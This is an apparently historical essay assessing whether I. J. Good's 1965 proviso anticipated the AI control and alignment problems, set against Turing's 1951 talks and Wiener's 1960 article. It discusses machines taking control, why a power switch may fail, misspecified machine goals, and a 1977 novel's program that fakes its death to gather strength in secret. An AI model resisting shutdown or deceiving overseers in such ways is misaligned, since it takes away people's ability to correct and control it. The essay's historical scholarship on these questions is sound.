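Turing (1951), in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC talk first broadcast on 15 May, warned that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" He suggested turning off the power in the same talk. He compared being surpassed by machines to being overtaken by pigs or rats, but said the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next millennium.

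Wilks, who traces the idea of superintelligence to Turing and Good, quotes Turing's passage without its references to pigs and rats or its relaxed timetable of a millennium. Wilks doesn't mark the cut, so Turing sounds more urgent than he was.

Turing was blunter in a second talk that year, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), given on the radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long, since they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage we would have to "expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872).

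Turing clearly went further than Good's sentence on the failure of control, because he expected people to lose control, whereas Good made it a condition. Turing also named a method of control that doesn't depend on the machine's goodwill, the power switch. He introduced it with the words "even if we could", which suggest some doubt that people could keep the machines subservient, but he didn't describe how a machine might stop them from using the switch. In these passages he also didn't discuss what aims people should give the machines, or propose any preparation.

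In the second talk, Turing reassured intellectuals who were afraid of losing their jobs that there would be plenty to do in "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say". He can't have intended a connection to Good's proviso, but people would have to succeed at this to follow the advice of Good's machine.

Historians disagree about how seriously to take Turing's forecast that machines would take control. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed it as "comic-strip stuff". Others think Turing was satirising intellectuals who valued their own superiority, and that he rather hoped machines would humble them. If they are right, he foresaw the loss of control but didn't regard it simply as a problem to solve. He also said that the danger could give us anxiety, so satire probably doesn't fully explain his remarks.

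### Wiener on purposes and delays

The mathematician Norbert Wiener has a much better claim than Turing to have anticipated the alignment problem, and a better claim than Good has from his proviso. Wiener lectured to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and *Science* printed a version of the lecture on 6 May 1960.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the common belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it, from which people inferred that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. His counterexample was a program that learned to play draughts. After ten to twenty hours of playing and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it, using tactics he might not have foreseen.

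Wiener's main argument is that controlling a machine takes timely information as well as the power to act. People may eventually be able to understand everything a machine does, but a machine that works much faster than they do may have finished before they understand it. A driver who sees the wall too late still hits it, even though his brakes work. Wiener also compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but he can't stand up because he gets no signals from them about his position.

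People may not know when to turn the machine off. This is a serious objection to relying on a power switch, because it applies even if the machine does nothing to protect itself.

Wiener's point about the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice also applies to the order of events in Good's proviso, in which the machine is built first and then tells us how to control it. In the fable, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and can't make it stop. Wiener pointed out that if the boy had needed to search his master's library for the right charm, he might have drowned before he found it. Good could reply that an ultraintelligent machine would find a method of control faster than people could, but they would then have to rely on the machine for that method while it was already running and not yet under control.

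This article is the source of the warning that Bostrom cites, about being sure of a fast machine's purpose before starting it. Wiener wanted that purpose to be what people really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He gave several examples of imitations:

- A bottle factory with the goal of maximum productivity bankrupts its owner by filling his warehouses with bottles he can't sell.
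- A machine that learns to fight from a war game wins on points and sacrifices the nation's survival, because the rules for winning the game weren't what people wanted from a war.
- In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money for his son's death.

Wiener had already made the point in an essay he drafted in 1949, which Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes. He wrote that machines would do what people ask for, which may not be what they should have asked for.

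Wiener saw that control may fail, that people choose a machine's purpose and may accidentally choose the wrong one, and that they have to get it right before they start the machine. He also related control to alignment sensibly, since the purpose matters most where people can't interfere. In Good's sentence, people's ability to interfere depends on the machine's disposition from the beginning, so if the disposition is wrong, they have no other means of control.

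Wiener is less definite about resistance. He compared the machine to a slave, whom the owner wants to be both intelligent and obedient. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", he wrote, and he supposed that many clever Greek slaves must have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. If this is true of machines, Good's proviso is close to impossible to meet, because he wanted a machine that was both far more intelligent than anybody and docile.

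The comparison doesn't prove much, because a Greek philosopher had purposes of his own before anyone enslaved him, and his intelligence helped him pursue them. A machine's purposes come from its design and training, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that great intelligence is compatible with almost any aim. Still, Wiener had published a direct challenge to the idea of a docile and very intelligent machine five years before Good's paper, and Good didn't answer it when he stated the proviso. The notes to Good's 1962 essay cite Turing's 1950 paper on thinking machines but not Wiener's article.

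Wiener wanted people's understanding of machines to keep pace with the machines' performance, and he urged scientists to use their imagination to examine where the new techniques might lead, but he didn't propose a research programme. He worried about machines that are fast, whether or not they are cleverer than people, and he didn't describe an intelligence explosion. He thought the brain would be better than the machine at some level "for a long time at least".

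### The case for Good

In 1965, Good described a machine that surpasses everybody at everything and can design its own successors, and he made its whole benefit to people depend on their being able to control it. Neither Turing in his talks nor Wiener in his article had done this. Someone who accepts Good's argument up to the proviso has to ask about control before concluding that the machine is worth having.

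The proviso is only one clause, but that isn't much of an objection to crediting Good with anticipating the control and alignment problems. Mathematicians often state a condition in a few words even when the theorem fails without it. Good had also written about extermination six years earlier, so the clause can be read as a brief reference to a danger he had already described. His line about the aim of serving human beings, in the IBM report of June 1959, slightly predates Wiener's lecture but came ten years after Wiener's essay.

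Barrat also takes the clause seriously. He concludes from it that keeping such a machine under control "isn't a given", a line quoted on a Roanoke College course page.

At least one writer also connected Good's hopes with the danger before the modern literature on the control problem. In a 1974 article that lukeprog quotes, Julius Lukasiewicz repeated almost word for word Good's claim that human survival may depend on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He then added that the machine might instead take over and make the human race redundant. The quoted passage repeats Good's word "redundant" but not his proviso.

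### The case against

Good used "provided that" rather freely. In the introduction to the same paper, he writes that an artificial neural network will largely take care of meaning "provided that the parameters are correctly chosen". He then explains that people will choose them by successive approximation, using speculation, theory and experiment, but he never explains how people will make the machine docile. Successive approximation would be a dangerous way to do that if an early failure could leave people unable to try again.

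In 1962 Good had written that machines could give effective political and economic advice provided that their suggestions were sensible and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". Only the second condition is a joke, made at the expense of the people taking the advice. The 1965 proviso reads more soberly, but it fits Good's habit of ending an optimistic claim with a qualification and moving on.

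Good's proviso left it to the machine to supply the method of control, and he omitted the proviso when he repeated his claim about the last invention in his Conclusions. That omission made the proviso easy to miss. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reproduces both statements of the claim without the proviso, having cut it from the one that originally included it.

On the proviso alone, the case against crediting Good is stronger. He noticed that people might not be able to control an ultraintelligent machine and saw that this mattered to his conclusion, so he did anticipate the control problem, but only thinly. He deserves some credit for anticipating the alignment problem in his 1959 lecture, but almost none for the proviso. Wiener explained the alignment problem much better, with examples, in a journal that far more scientists read.

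### Reading later ideas into an old clause

lukeprog credits Good's 1959 lecture with "the need for human-friendly goals for machine superintelligence", and lists the 1965 paper only as further reading under that entry. He is right to credit the lecture rather than the paper. But the modern term "human-friendly goals" suggests a worked-out idea like Yudkowsky's, whereas Good wrote a single sentence about an aim.

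The same timeline describes a 1977 novel, Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P1*, as containing a "treacherous turn", a term from Bostrom's book, which was still unpublished in 2012. The label fits because Ryan described the behaviour himself, with a program that fakes its own death and gathers strength in secret. Good's clause, by contrast, doesn't describe any of the ideas that people find in it.

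Muehlhauser warns against thinking that such ideas appeared all at once in the minds of "a Few Great Men". His own list supports the warning, and so does its omission of Wiener. Even Good's strongest claim to priority, the intelligence explosion, needs some qualification. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a short history of work on preventing AI from causing an existential catastrophe, quote the paragraph with the proviso but credit Good as the first to propose the explosion. The mathematician John von Neumann had come close in 1949, when he argued that above a certain level of complexity, machines could build machines more complex than themselves, and that this process could become "explosive".

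The word "control" may also mislead a modern reader. Good called the brain "a complex communication and control system", using the word as engineers did, for whatever keeps a system steady. In a note to the 1962 essay, he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might be "mentally unbalanced", just as a company or a country can be too large to organise. Keeping an ultraintelligent machine under control might therefore have meant, in part, keeping it sane, and a docile machine would be one that told people how to do so. Good probably meant more than this, since he had already written about machines exterminating people. But he didn't describe a contest between people and a machine over the off switch until 1970.

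The six tests also reflect hindsight, because they are based on what later writers thought important. Good would score much better on tests of how well he anticipated present debates about the welfare of AI systems, because he asked questions about machines that feel pain.

A reader in 1965 who knew nothing of what came later could have learned from Good's sentence that people might be unable to control an ultraintelligent machine, and that they shouldn't count on its benefits unless they could. She couldn't have learned from it that a machine might do exactly what people had asked for and still ruin them. Norbert Wiener's "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" had already given that warning in *Science* on 6 May 1960.
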